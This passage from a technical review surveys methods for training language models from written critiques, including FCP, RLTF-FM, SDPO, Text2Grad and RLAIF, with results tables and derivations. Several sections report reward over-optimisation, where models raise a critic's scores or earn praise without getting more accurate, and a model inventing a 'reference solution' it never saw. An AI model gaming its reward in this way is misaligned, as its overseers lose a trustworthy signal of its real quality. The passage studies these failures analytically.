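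Each online round therefore applies the critic's judgement again. With a single favourable comment c⁺ and perfect fitting, the learner's distribution after n rounds would be proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × p(c⁺ | x, y)^(n+1)

which is how the share of sign errors falls from 27% to 5% in the table.

Luo and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, with these average scores in percent:

| Training | Five maths tests | Three general reasoning tests |
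|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| FCP, offline stage only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| FCP, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The full method did about as well as the best score-based method on both sets of tests. Its lead of 0.3 points means little, since changing the batch size alone moved FCP's maths average from 35.3 to 38.7. GRPO learned from scores that GPT-5-nano gave alongside its comments, so this is a fair comparison of comments and scores from the same critic. It does not show how FCP would compare with GRPO using an exact answer checker, which is usually available in maths. In the offline stage, learning from comments on both good and bad answers worked slightly worse than discarding the bad ones.

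The title's "without scalar rewards" also needs qualifying. For the offline stage, Luo and colleagues chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, which requires some way of checking them. They also used the critic's scores to decide which comments were favourable. In theory, too, FCP has a scalar reward. Luo and colleagues prove that P(y | x, c⁺) is the policy that maximises

E[ log p(c⁺ | x, y) ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

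so the implicit reward is the log-probability of praise, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. FCP's practical advantage is that nobody has to calculate that probability.

The comments did not have to be expert. Under the same settings, the maths average was 32.8% with casual comments in the style of an ordinary user and 35.3% with comments in the style of a professional reviewer. However, GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds in a single reply, so they differed more in wording than in quality of judgement.

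### Does asking for praise produce better answers?

Luo and colleagues gave the trained learner different comments and measured its answers on MATH500, where the original model scored 63.8%:

| Comment in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Answers containing code (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5 | 22.7 | 605 |
| Correct, but verbose | 61.1 | 46.3 | 722 |
| Correct and clear, but with superfluous code | 53.9 | 74.3 | 659 |
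| Incoherent and incomplete | 17.1 | 55.6 | 1,442 |

The comment affects more than style. Praise raised accuracy by about 5 points over the original model, but harsh criticism lowered it by 47 points.

Both comments in the two middle rows call the answer correct, yet accuracy fell below the original model's. The learner may have associated rambling or code-filled answers with wrong ones, and reproduced the errors along with the style. It seems to treat a comment as a description of a familiar type of answer instead of a list of separate requirements.

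This matters for the hope that FCP can produce better answers than any in its training data. Luo and colleagues compare it to an image generator that can draw a banana surfing after training on pictures of a banana on a table and a man surfing. Similarly, a model trained only on answers with comments like "correct but verbose" and "concise, but wrong sign in step 2" might learn to write a short correct solution. The formula doesn't guarantee this. P(y | x, c) only reweights answers that the original model could already give, and it is undefined for comments that the critic would never make. Any new combination would have to come from the model's general grasp of language. The experiments did not test whether FCP can make such combinations, because every question in the offline stage came with a correct answer.

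Repeated sampling is a more reliable way to improve on the original examples. After several cycles, ALT's summaries scored an average of 3.58, compared with 2.89 for the human-written summaries the model first learned to imitate. But these scores came from the same reward model that supplied the labels.

When the favourable comments in FCP's online stage mentioned conciseness, answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable. Short answers easily earned this praise, which made the next answers shorter still. Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length, after which answers grew steadily longer, as they often do under GRPO.

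More generally, each online round trains the model towards whatever is most likely to earn praise. If confident but wrong solutions earned "clear and correct" more reliably than right ones, further rounds would make them more common. Luo and colleagues argue that FCP is less prone to this than GRPO, because it reached similar accuracy while GPT-5-nano gave its answers lower scores. GRPO does seem to have raised its scores in ways that did not improve accuracy. But both methods reached their peak accuracy within 30 training steps, so the experiment cannot show whether FCP would do the same over a longer run.

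### Predicting the teacher's reply

Weston called his version of prediction, which learned without any reward, *forward prediction*. His network took a story and a question as input and ranked the possible answers. An added layer compared this ranking with the answer the learner had given to predict the teacher's reply. If the learner had said "hallway" and the network ranked "bathroom" far higher, the teacher would probably say no. Wrong rankings led to bad predictions, so training the network to predict the replies also improved its rankings. After training, Weston removed the added layer, and the remaining network could answer questions.

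On the story questions, forward prediction without rewards scored between 98% and 100%, even when only 1% of the answers in the training data were right. Imitating rewarded answers scored between 20% and 29%, because no answers were rewarded. But the teacher in this condition gave the correct answer after every mistake. With a teacher who said only whether an answer was right, forward prediction scored 93% when 50% of the answers in the data were right, 54% when 10% were, and 30% when 1% were.

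Weston explains that a model cannot predict "right" or "wrong" unless it knows the right answer, but this holds only if there is no easier clue. He tried a version of the data in which half of the wrong answers came from always saying "bathroom", and accuracy fell from 93% to 68%. The network could often predict "wrong" just from the word "bathroom".

Prediction and rewards worked best together. When half the answers in the training data were right, each method alone averaged 52% on the film questions, and the combination averaged 69%.

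### RLTF-FM

Song and colleagues use the same combination in RLTF-FM, where FM stands for feedback modelling. Over a conversation of H rounds, the prediction loss is

L_FM = E[ Σ −log π(c_h | x_h, y_h) ], summed over the rounds h

with an added instruction that asks the learner to write a critique. Training maximises

J_multi − λ × L_FM

where J_multi is the total reward from the previous section and λ sets the weight of the prediction loss.

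When the learner makes the sign error in our example, the solution gets a reward of 0, and the second term trains the learner to predict the critique "wrong sign in step 2". To predict "step 2" reliably, the learner has to find the error. The two correct solutions both get a reward of 1, but the learner must still tell them apart to predict which one the critic will call verbose. Unlike FCP, this method never trains the learner to write the wrong solution, because the prediction loss applies only to the words of the critique.

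Two-round GRPO maximises J_multi alone, so comparing it with RLTF-FM shows what the prediction loss adds. The scores are for first answers without comments, on the same tests and scales as before:

| Test | GRPO, two rounds | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 35.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 95.0 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 38.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 52.3 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 57.8 | 63.6 |
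| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| LitBench (stories) | 6.41 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 6.29 | 6.39 |

RLTF-FM's advantage over RLTF-SD did not extend to writing, where RLTF-SD did better on both tests.

As with RLTF-SD, some of RLTF-FM's improvement may be ordinary distillation. When the critic's comment included the solution, learning to predict the comment meant learning to write the solution. The learner could then surpass its own best previous answers, which the FCP formula cannot guarantee, but only by drawing on the critic's ability. Song and colleagues did not test RLTF-FM with comments that stated only whether an answer was correct, so it is unclear how much it depends on the detail in the comments.

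### Why prediction might help

Song and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for early training, when the learner's answers have hardly changed. If a fraction ε of answers succeed, the signal-to-noise ratio of the reward in any direction of weight space is at most √ε, so the learner needs on the order of 1/ε answers to tell whether to move forwards or backwards in that direction. Untrained Llama solved 0.1% of the Binary Matrix puzzles, so it would need about a thousand answers.

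More answers would not solve a second problem. Successful answers may all push the weights in a few similar directions, leaving others that the task requires almost untouched. Predicting comments can supply a signal in these neglected directions. After T updates with step size ρ, the expected squared distance that the weights w have moved along them is

E[ ‖Π(w_T − w_0)‖² ] = ρ²λ² × ( T × tr(ΠCΠ) + T² × ‖Πm‖² )

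where Π keeps only the neglected directions, and m and C are the mean and covariance of the gradient from predicting comments. The first term comes from variety in the comments. The second comes from consistent differences between the critic's comments and the learner's predictions, and it dominates in the long run.

The theorem shows only movement, and Song and colleagues state that they do not prove any gain in reward. They also assume that the comments provide a signal in the neglected directions, which is most of what one would want to know. A critic who wrote only about irrelevant details could satisfy the same assumptions. The argument makes the experimental gains less surprising, but the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

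### From predicting criticism to acting on it

In Weston's network, the predicted reply depended on the ranking of answers, so better predictions required better answers. A language model has no built-in link between predicting comments and answering well. Although it uses the same weights to solve problems and to criticise solutions, it could learn to recognise sign errors and still make them in its own solutions.

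Luo and colleagues also tried *critique fine-tuning*, which trains a model only to write comments on answers. With the same GPT-5-nano comments as FCP, it reduced the maths average from 27.0% to 9.1%. They attribute the drop to the comments being short and coarse, since the method can work well with detailed critiques. The model may also have got worse because it never practised solving problems during this training. RLTF-FM avoids that risk by continuing to reward good answers.

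A learner that can predict its critic's comments can also replace the critic after training, by answering, criticising its own answer and revising. Song and colleagues tried this for up to five rounds on Knights and Knaves puzzles and MATH500. The procedure keeps the last answer, and no checker stops it when an answer is correct, so new attempts alone should not raise accuracy.

They also tried training self-criticism with rewards alone, scoring each critique by whether the revision that followed was correct. On the maths problems, the improvement over the rounds was about the same as when the critiques weren't trained. Adding the prediction loss made the improvement much larger, so the learner seems to have learned something about criticism from the critic's words that it did not learn from the success of its revisions. The gains still levelled off after a few rounds.

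## Credit assignment across tokens, rounds and players

The comment "wrong sign in step 2" locates a mistake, but most of the methods described so far don't use that location when they update the learner's weights. GRPO and RLTF-SD, for example, give every token in an answer the same advantage, so a correct first step gets the same penalty as a wrong second one. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out what caused a good or bad result. It arises between a learner and a critic across the tokens in an answer, the rounds in a conversation, and the two players. Most of the recent research concerns tokens.

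### Rescoring an answer after reading the comment

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. It relies on the fact that a model can often find its own mistake once it has read an error message. One training round goes as follows:

1. The learner answers a question several times.
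2. Each answer gets feedback, which may be an error message, a failed test, or a correct answer from the same group.
3. The same model reads the question and the feedback, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of the original answer. In this role it is called the *self-teacher*, and it writes nothing new.
4. Training moves the learner's probabilities towards the self-teacher's.

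The advantage of a token v at position t is

A_t(v) = log [ π(v | x, f, y_<t) / π(v | x, y_<t) ]

where x is the question, f is the feedback, and y_<t is the part of the answer before that position. The advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely.

In one example from the paper, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The learner writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the comment is "Don't include n." Suppose the probabilities are as follows:

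| Token | Without the comment | With the comment | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "def", at the start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.25 |
| "+", after "n" | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 | −0.25 |
| ")", which the learner could have written instead of "+" | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.98 | none |

The GRPO figure assumes that one of four attempts succeeded, and it omits the division by the standard deviation, as Hübotter and colleagues do. GRPO gives "def" and the plus sign the same negative advantage. SDPO lowers the probability of the plus sign, leaves that of "def" unchanged, and raises that of the closing bracket, which the learner never wrote. Under SDPO, the "1" after the plus sign would get an advantage close to zero, because a 1 is likely to follow "n +" with or without the comment.

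Rescoring is much faster than writing a revision, because the model can process all the tokens of an existing answer at once. But the self-teacher has the same weights as the learner, so it changes whenever the learner does. When Hübotter and colleagues let it change freely, training eventually diverged, and accuracy on programming problems peaked at 36.1%. Freezing the self-teacher raised the peak to 48.8%, and two methods of updating it slowly raised the peak to 49.3% and 50.6%.

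Including the original attempt in the self-teacher's prompt biased the self-teacher towards that attempt and lowered the trained learner's accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%.

### Where SDPO beat GRPO and where it did not

The main test used Qwen3 8B and 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy and GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Fine-tuning on correct answers written by the self-teacher, which resembles the earlier methods that train on revisions, reached 42.7%.

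Hübotter and colleagues also tried averaging SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in an answer received the same value. This version beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO. Part of the gain over GRPO therefore came from the information in the feedback, and part from assigning credit to particular tokens.

The feedback included more than comments, however. After 60 training steps, learners reached 39.9% when their self-teacher saw only error messages and test results, 42.6% when it saw only the learner's own correct answers, and 48.3% when it saw both.

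Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, point out that training and evaluation used the same 131 problems. Half of the tests were hidden during training, but the scores still measure progress on problems used in training. The comparison with GRPO is still fair because GRPO was also trained on these problems. The paper's comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5% without this training, is less informative.

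In science and tool use, the environment gave no comments, so the only feedback was a correct answer from the same group. Hübotter and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. These are the best scores within five hours of training, in percent:

| Task | Qwen3 8B, GRPO | Qwen3 8B, SDPO | Olmo3 7B, GRPO | Olmo3 7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
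| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

GRPO scored higher than SDPO on biology with both models and on tool use with Olmo. Olmo's 23-point gain in chemistry accounts for about 70% of SDPO's total lead. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) later ran a similar comparison with Qwen3 8B in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*. SDPO again led overall, but this time it was 1.5 points ahead on biology and 2.2 behind on tool use. The biology test has only 50 questions and the tool-use test has 68, so small differences on either probably mean little.

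SDPO also needs a learner that can interpret feedback. It outperformed GRPO only slightly on the smallest Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5 1.5B. Combining the two methods' advantage estimates, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones.

When a model trains on one hard problem at a time, error messages can guide training even before the first success. Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on nine programming problems so hard that 64 attempts by Qwen3 8B had less than a 3% chance of producing a solution. To reach a 22% chance of having found a solution, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as either independent sampling or a conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. After 2,750 attempts, the chances were 53.2% for SDPO, 41.5% for independent sampling and 35.6% for the conversation.

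On most of the hard problems, the self-teacher could not produce any correct answers at the start, but it could still help by making particular mistakes less likely. The sample is small and includes only problems that at least one of the three methods eventually solved.

### When a change in probability is not credit

A token deserves credit if choosing it makes success more likely. SDPO measures how much the feedback changes the model's prediction of the token, which may be something else. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value*, examine when the two agree. In the simplest ideal case, the feedback amounts to the statement that the answer will succeed, and the model draws exactly the right conclusion from it. Bayes' rule then gives

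π(v | success) / π(v) = P(success | v) / P(success)

Under these conditions, if a token's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.15, that token cuts the chance of success to a quarter of what it was, for example from 40% to 10%. Real comments do not meet these conditions. They vary in length, format and how much they reveal, and any of these differences can change the probability of a token that has no effect on the result.

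Nguyen and colleagues suggest averaging the token scores over each answer before training, to check whether correct answers score higher than incorrect ones. They tried this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, using scores that compared a helpful explanation with a misleading one. A correct answer outscored an incorrect one 50.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. When they added the scores to training in five ways, accuracy ended between 24.2% and 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for GRPO alone.

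In biology, Qwen3 8B passed the same check, with correct answers scoring higher 81% to 92% of the time. SDPO training then improved its results by 27% to 28%. The two cases differ in the model, the subject and the extra information, which in biology was the correct answer. Comparing them therefore doesn't explain why the scores failed on AIME, but it suggests that the check is worth running. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) proposes a similar check that compares correct and incorrect answers to the same problem, so that differences in difficulty cannot distort the result.

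Kim and colleagues found one way the scores can mislead. They gave a DeepSeek model 100 maths problems that it could solve only some of the time. Without help, it solved 30% of them and used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 182 times per answer. With a full solution in the prompt, it solved 98% and used these words about 9 times. A self-teacher with the solution in its prompt does not need these words, so it gives them a low probability, and SDPO treats them as mistakes. The learner will not have the solution, so it needs to detect when an approach is failing.

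On AIME 2024, SDPO with full solutions lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Kim and colleagues then penalised ten words that express hesitation during GRPO training. Answers became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than under SDPO. Suppressing hesitation therefore seems to cause at least part of SDPO's loss in accuracy.

Shorter reasoning did no harm in chemistry, possibly because the questions come in only six types. When trained on 128 maths problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high scores on those problems. At 512 problems, it began to fall behind GRPO even in training.

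These experiments used solutions, which reveal much more than a comment such as "Don't include n." In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation in mathematics, Robert and Qader (2026) rank kinds of extra information by how much each presupposes the solution. They consider a final answer the riskiest and feedback on errors among the safest, but acknowledge that the evidence only partly supports this ranking.

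### A target the learner cannot reach

Self-distillation can also teach the learner to behave as if it had seen the hint. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) used OPSD, a method similar to SDPO in which the self-teacher sees a reference solution, to train a model that reads images and text. The trained model began to cite a "reference solution" in its reasoning when it had not been given one. In one case, it started again because its calculation did not match this imaginary solution. These citations became more frequent during training, while accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

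Suppose a problem has two equally good solutions, one that begins by factoring and one that begins by substituting. A self-teacher gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever opening it has seen. The learner cannot know which solution that was, so its best policy is to give each opening a probability of 0.5. Even then, it will not match the self-teacher on any single example. Yang and colleagues prove that

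distillation loss = loss against the average self-teacher + I(Y_t; R | X, Y_<t)

The last term is the *mutual information* between the next token and the hint R, which measures how much the self-teacher's choice depends on the hint. The learner cannot reduce this term. It has no effect on the average update, but each example still pulls the learner towards one particular hint. Yang and colleagues argue that, over many updates, the learner starts to memorise which hints go with which problems.

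In RLSD, the reward determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the self-teacher adjusts only the size of the change. If an answer fails, tokens that the self-teacher disfavours are penalised more. In the Python example, the plus sign became four times less likely after the comment, but RLSD limits the adjustment to 20% and initially gives it half weight. The plus sign would therefore get an advantage of −0.275, while "def" would keep −0.25.

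RLSD scored an average of 56.2% on five tests, compared with 53.9% for GRPO, 52.7% for SDPO, 52.5% for OPSD and 51.5% for the untrained model. Yang and colleagues reduced RLSD's adjustment to zero over the first 50 of 200 training steps, after which RLSD was the same as GRPO. RLSD's 2.3-point lead over GRPO is surprisingly large for such a small and temporary change, and the results table gives no margins of error.

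*CEPO* (2026) reports worse results for the two self-distillation methods, OPSD and SDPO, which both scored below the untrained model on four of five tests. Such different results suggest that these methods are sensitive to details of the set-up.

*Le Critique* (2026) uses no imitation and instead gives the extra information to a separate *value model*, which estimates the learner's chance of success from each point in the answer. These estimates serve as the baseline. If they are accurate, the average update still points towards higher reward. But the information must not depend on what the learner writes after the point being estimated. This rules out most comments, because a critic writes them after reading the whole answer. Self-distillation has no such restriction, so it can use these comments.

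### Directing the signal

Liu and colleagues address a different weakness of SDPO, that it gives every question about the same weight. GRPO's total update for a question is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed, so the update is largest for questions the learner gets right about half the time. Liu and colleagues multiply SDPO's loss by the same quantity. With eight attempts per question, the weight is 0.50 for four successes, 0.33 for one, and zero for none or eight. They then rescale the weights to average 1 across the questions with nonzero weight.

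Weighting by √(p(1 − p)) raised Qwen3 8B's average on science and tool use from 71.6% to 74.8%. Without the square root, the average was 71.3%, so the exact form mattered. The gains were largest in physics and biology, where the tests have only 80 and 50 questions.

Skipping questions that the learner always fails loses little when the only feedback is one of its own correct answers, because it has none to show the self-teacher. But when the feedback is comments, skipping those questions would discard the problems where feedback can help most, including the very hard programming problems that SDPO sometimes solved.

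The form of the comment also affects which tokens are penalized. A reference solution may differ from the learner's answer in notation and approach. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a self-teacher with such a solution lowers the probability of tokens throughout the learner's answer, penalizing its style along with its errors. A *step-aligned critique* copies the learner's correct steps and rewrites only the wrong ones. With this critique, the negative advantages concentrated on the errors, and the correct steps gained probability. In their review, Robert and Qader report that such a critique beat a reference solution by 5.27 points and GRPO by 16.11.

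Copying a correct step into the prompt makes that step easier to predict, so some of its positive advantage must come from repetition. The critic has already marked which steps are correct, and the self-teacher mainly converts those marks into advantages. If the critic mistakenly copied a wrong step as correct, that step's probability would rise too.

### Tying phrases to parts of the answer

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly links comments to tokens. GPT-4o writes a comment on an answer and lists the good and poor spans of text that the comment refers to. Every token in a good span receives +1, every token in a poor span −1, and all others 0. Wang and colleagues then train Llama 3.1 8B to write such comments and lists, and use the token values from its lists as rewards in PPO.

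Unlike SDPO, PPO passes some of the reward back to earlier tokens. With a typical decay factor of 0.95 per token, and ignoring the value model's corrections, a reward of −1 contributes about −0.60 to the advantage of the token ten places earlier. This makes sense if an early choice led to the later mistake. SDPO gives an early token a negative advantage only if the self-teacher assigns that token a lower probability than the student does.

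Anyone can read Text2Grad's lists and check them, which is harder with a self-teacher's probabilities. Wang and colleagues report that the trained Llama model was 82% to 94% accurate according to human annotators, depending on the task. However, it often disagreed with GPT-4o about which tokens to mark as negative:

| Task | Share of its negative tokens that GPT-4o also marked negative | Share of GPT-4o's negative tokens that it found |
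|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 58% | 43% |
| General questions | 46% | 22% |
| Programming | 84% | 71% |

The model did best on programming, perhaps because programming errors often have a definite location. On general questions, more than half of the tokens it penalised were ones GPT-4o had not marked as poor. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that Text2Grad beat reinforcement learning that used a single score on all three kinds of task.

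Some faults, such as omissions, can't be located in any span of the text. In one of the paper's examples, the comment is that a summary leaves out the writer's worry that a manuscript may be rejected. The spans marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", neither of which is the missing information. Penalising them might make room for something better, but the reward does not indicate what to add. A self-teacher could in principle raise the probability of the missing words where they belong.

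### Which round earned the success

Credit is even harder to assign when a conversation has several rounds and the reward comes only at the end. Suppose a learner asks a useful question, then gives a wrong answer, and finally guesses correctly. In its basic form, GRPO gives all three turns the same positive advantage. With the discount of 0.7 per round that Cook and colleagues use, success in the third round counts in full for the guess but only 0.49 for the question. The discount therefore gives the most credit to the last turn of a successful dialogue, regardless of which turn it was.

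With enough dialogues, the model should still learn that the question is useful. If dialogues with the question succeed 60% of the time and the others 20% of the time, training will make asking more likely on average. But in a group of eight dialogues, four of each kind, the dialogues without the question still have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least as often as those with it. Smaller differences in success rate are easier to miss.

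A more direct method is to estimate the chance of eventual success before and after each round. The credit for a round is then the change in this chance. For the dialogue above, the figures might be:

| Point in the dialogue | Chance of eventual success | Credit for the round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | |
| After the question and the reply | 60% | +0.40 |
| After the wrong answer and the comment | 25% | −0.35 |
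| After the correct guess | 100% | +0.75 |

The guess gets the most credit in this dialogue, but the effect of luck cancels out over many dialogues. A guess that succeeds a quarter of the time earns +0.75 when right and −0.25 when wrong, which averages to zero, while the question's +0.40 does not cancel out.

A researcher can estimate these percentages by returning to each point and having the learner and critic finish the conversation many times. Sixteen continuations from each of the first three points would add 48 partial dialogues, and the estimate of a true 60% chance would still have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. A value model would take less compute, but it would have to learn to judge unfinished conversations.

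Natural Language Reinforcement Learning replaces the percentage with a *language value function*, a written explanation of why a position is good or bad. After the question, the explanation might be that the learner now knows what the task requires but has not yet dealt with one special case. Unlike the figure of 60%, this could help the learner choose its next move. But dividing a numerical reward among rounds requires subtraction, so something would still have to turn the explanation into a number.

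Another option is to ask a judge which steps were wrong. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) does this for failed attempts at household tasks in ALFWorld, tasks with software tools, and customer service. Each step consists of the learner's reasoning, an action and the environment's response, much like a conversation round in which the critic is a program. GPT-5.6 Sol marks one or two mistaken steps and writes a short correction for each. The labels can then be used to compare how strongly different kinds of hint make the self-teacher disagree with the learner at the mistaken steps.

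Having a judge mark mistakes takes much less compute than replaying the conversation, but the judge marks steps that look wrong, whether or not changing them would have led to success. It must find at least one mistake in every failed attempt, and it has no way to mark a step as good when a later error made the attempt fail. Before training on such labels, one would want to replay some conversations with the marked step corrected and see how often they succeed.

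### Learner or critic

When a revision succeeds, the critic and the learner share the credit, but their contributions may be very unequal. A learner may usually correct itself without useful feedback, or keep repeating its first answer despite excellent feedback, so the critic will look better or worse than it is. This matters most when training also rewards the critic.

The contributions may not even have a unique division. Suppose these are the success rates on second attempts:

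| | "Try again" | Detailed comment |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained learner | 20% | 25% |
| Trained learner | 30% | 70% |

The comment adds 5 points for the untrained learner and 40 for the trained one. Training adds 10 points without a detailed comment and 45 with one. Together they add 50 points, 35 of which appear only when both are present. The *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory, averages each one's contribution over the two orders in which they could be added. It gives 22.5 points to the comment and 27.5 to the training. This is a reasonable way to share the credit, but the effect of removing either one has to be read from the table.

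*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* filled in a much larger table of this kind, but its results are averages over many conversations. To measure the value of a particular comment, one has to keep the learner and its first answer fixed and change only what the learner reads next. The choice of replacement determines what the test measures:

- Removing the comment measures its whole effect, including the information that the first answer was wrong.
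- Replacing it with "incorrect, try again" measures the effect of the detail. Bezalel and colleagues and Song and colleagues both trained versions with comments like this.
- Swapping in a comment on another answer to the same problem separates advice about this answer from general help with the problem.
- Swapping in a comment on another problem shows whether the content matters at all.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that SDPO-style scores might be high just because a comment shares words with the answer it describes. To test this, they scored each answer using a comment on a different answer to the same problem. The scores still did not reliably separate correct from incorrect answers on AIME, so shared wording was not the main reason for the failure.

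Ichihara and colleagues, whom Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that self-distillation kept much of its benefit when the self-teacher was given a worked solution to a different problem, even one the researchers had deliberately corrupted. Models that seem to learn from feedback may therefore partly be learning a style of answer from any well-presented example. A study cannot detect this if its only comparison is between training with a comment and training without one.

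Other comparisons show that content can matter a great deal. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which a stronger model, given different kinds of extra information, taught a weaker one. On the C-Eval exam benchmark, the weaker model scored 63.0% when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5% when it had the final answer, and 71.3% when it had step-by-step hints. A test with only one kind of information would have missed that hints made the teacher more useful while the answer made it less useful.

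All of these experiments measure the average value of a kind of comment. Judging a single comment is harder. If six of eight revisions succeed with the comment and two of eight succeed without it, the estimated effect is 50 percentage points, but the standard error is about 22. Across thousands of comments from one critic, such tests can give a reliable average long before they can show which comments helped.

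## AI feedback and the conversion of comments into rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses numerical rewards, so a comment must be converted into a reward before it can affect learning. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) did this with a simple statistical model. They paired 208 people for a game in which one player steered a robot that collected coloured shapes. The other player, who alone could see what each shape was worth, sent chat messages after each of ten levels. The model split every message into a sentiment and the features it referred to. "I think Yellow is bad" became −16 for yellow objects, and "Keep it up excellent" became +17 for whatever the robot had just collected. A regression then estimated the value of each colour and shape from the messages.

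This conversion keeps most of what the learner needs, because the value of a colour also applies on the next level. But it depends on a list of every feature that could matter, and nobody can write such a list for essays or medical advice. Researchers now usually ask a language model to read the answers and return a preference or a score, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, RLAIF began with preferences between pairs of answers and later expanded to written lists of criteria.

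### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain its refusals, without using any human labels of harm. People supplied 16 short principles and a few worked examples. The method uses a model's judgement in two ways.

In the supervised stage, the model criticises its own answer and rewrites it. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. When told to identify anything harmful in its reply, the model writes that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When told to remove the harmful content, it advises against the idea. Bai and colleagues repeated this process four times for each of 182,831 prompts, picking a principle at random each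 time, and fine-tuned a model on the revisions. As in ILF, the critiques are not used in the fine-tuning.

The critiques may not have mattered much. When Bai and colleagues skipped them and asked directly for a revision, small models produced more harmful revisions, but large models did about as well as they did with critiques. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than its first answers. The instruction to remove harmful content was probably enough for a capable model.

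The reinforcement learning stage turns the model's judgement into a reward. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt, and a feedback model receives both as options in a multiple-choice question, along with a principle, such as choosing what a wise and polite person would say. The feedback model's probabilities for options A and B become the label for that pair. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on these labels, mixed with 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness, and then used its scores as the reward.

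Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels. Part of this advantage came from a change in instructions. Crowdworkers in the evaluation were told to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasiveness.

Too much training also made the assistant overly harsh, or led it to tell users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most harmful prompts. This is *over-optimisation*, in which the score from a stand-in judge keeps rising while the quality it should measure falls.

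### From a rationale to a reward

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe the conversion in enough detail to show where the words disappear. Suppose a judge compares two summaries of a Reddit post:

1. The judge writes a rationale. It might be that summary 1 reads well but omits the cause of the argument, while summary 2 includes it.
2. With the rationale in its prompt, the judge gives a probability to each of the tokens "1" and "2". It might give summary 2 a probability of 0.8.
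3. The judge repeats the comparison with the summaries in the opposite order, because judges tend to favour one position. If summary 2 now gets 0.5, the average is 0.65.
4. A reward model learns to score summaries so that the scores of each pair reproduce the label. For a label of 0.65, summary 2 should score ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, higher than summary 1.
5. Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to train the learner.

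The rationale affects the label in step 2, but later steps don't use its text. A judge that preferred summary 2 for its grammar could produce the same 0.65. The reward model may still learn from thousands of labels that omissions are bad, but it could also learn that longer summaries tend to be preferred, since both patterns fit this example.

Bai and colleagues lost even more information when their judge reasoned before choosing. The judge usually named an option at the end of its reasoning, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and training on these labels made the assistant's responses more extreme. They therefore limited every probability to between 40% and 60%. A preference of 99% and one of 61% both became 60%, so the labels recorded little more than which answer won. This worked better than keeping the extreme values.

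Lee and colleagues compared AI labels with human ones by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on each. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels (RLAIF) to those from the model before reinforcement learning 71% of the time. For the model trained on human labels, the figure was 73%. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% for RLAIF and 64% for human labels. In direct comparisons, neither kind of training was significantly better. On prompts that tested for harm, 88% of responses were harmless after RLAIF, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before either. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

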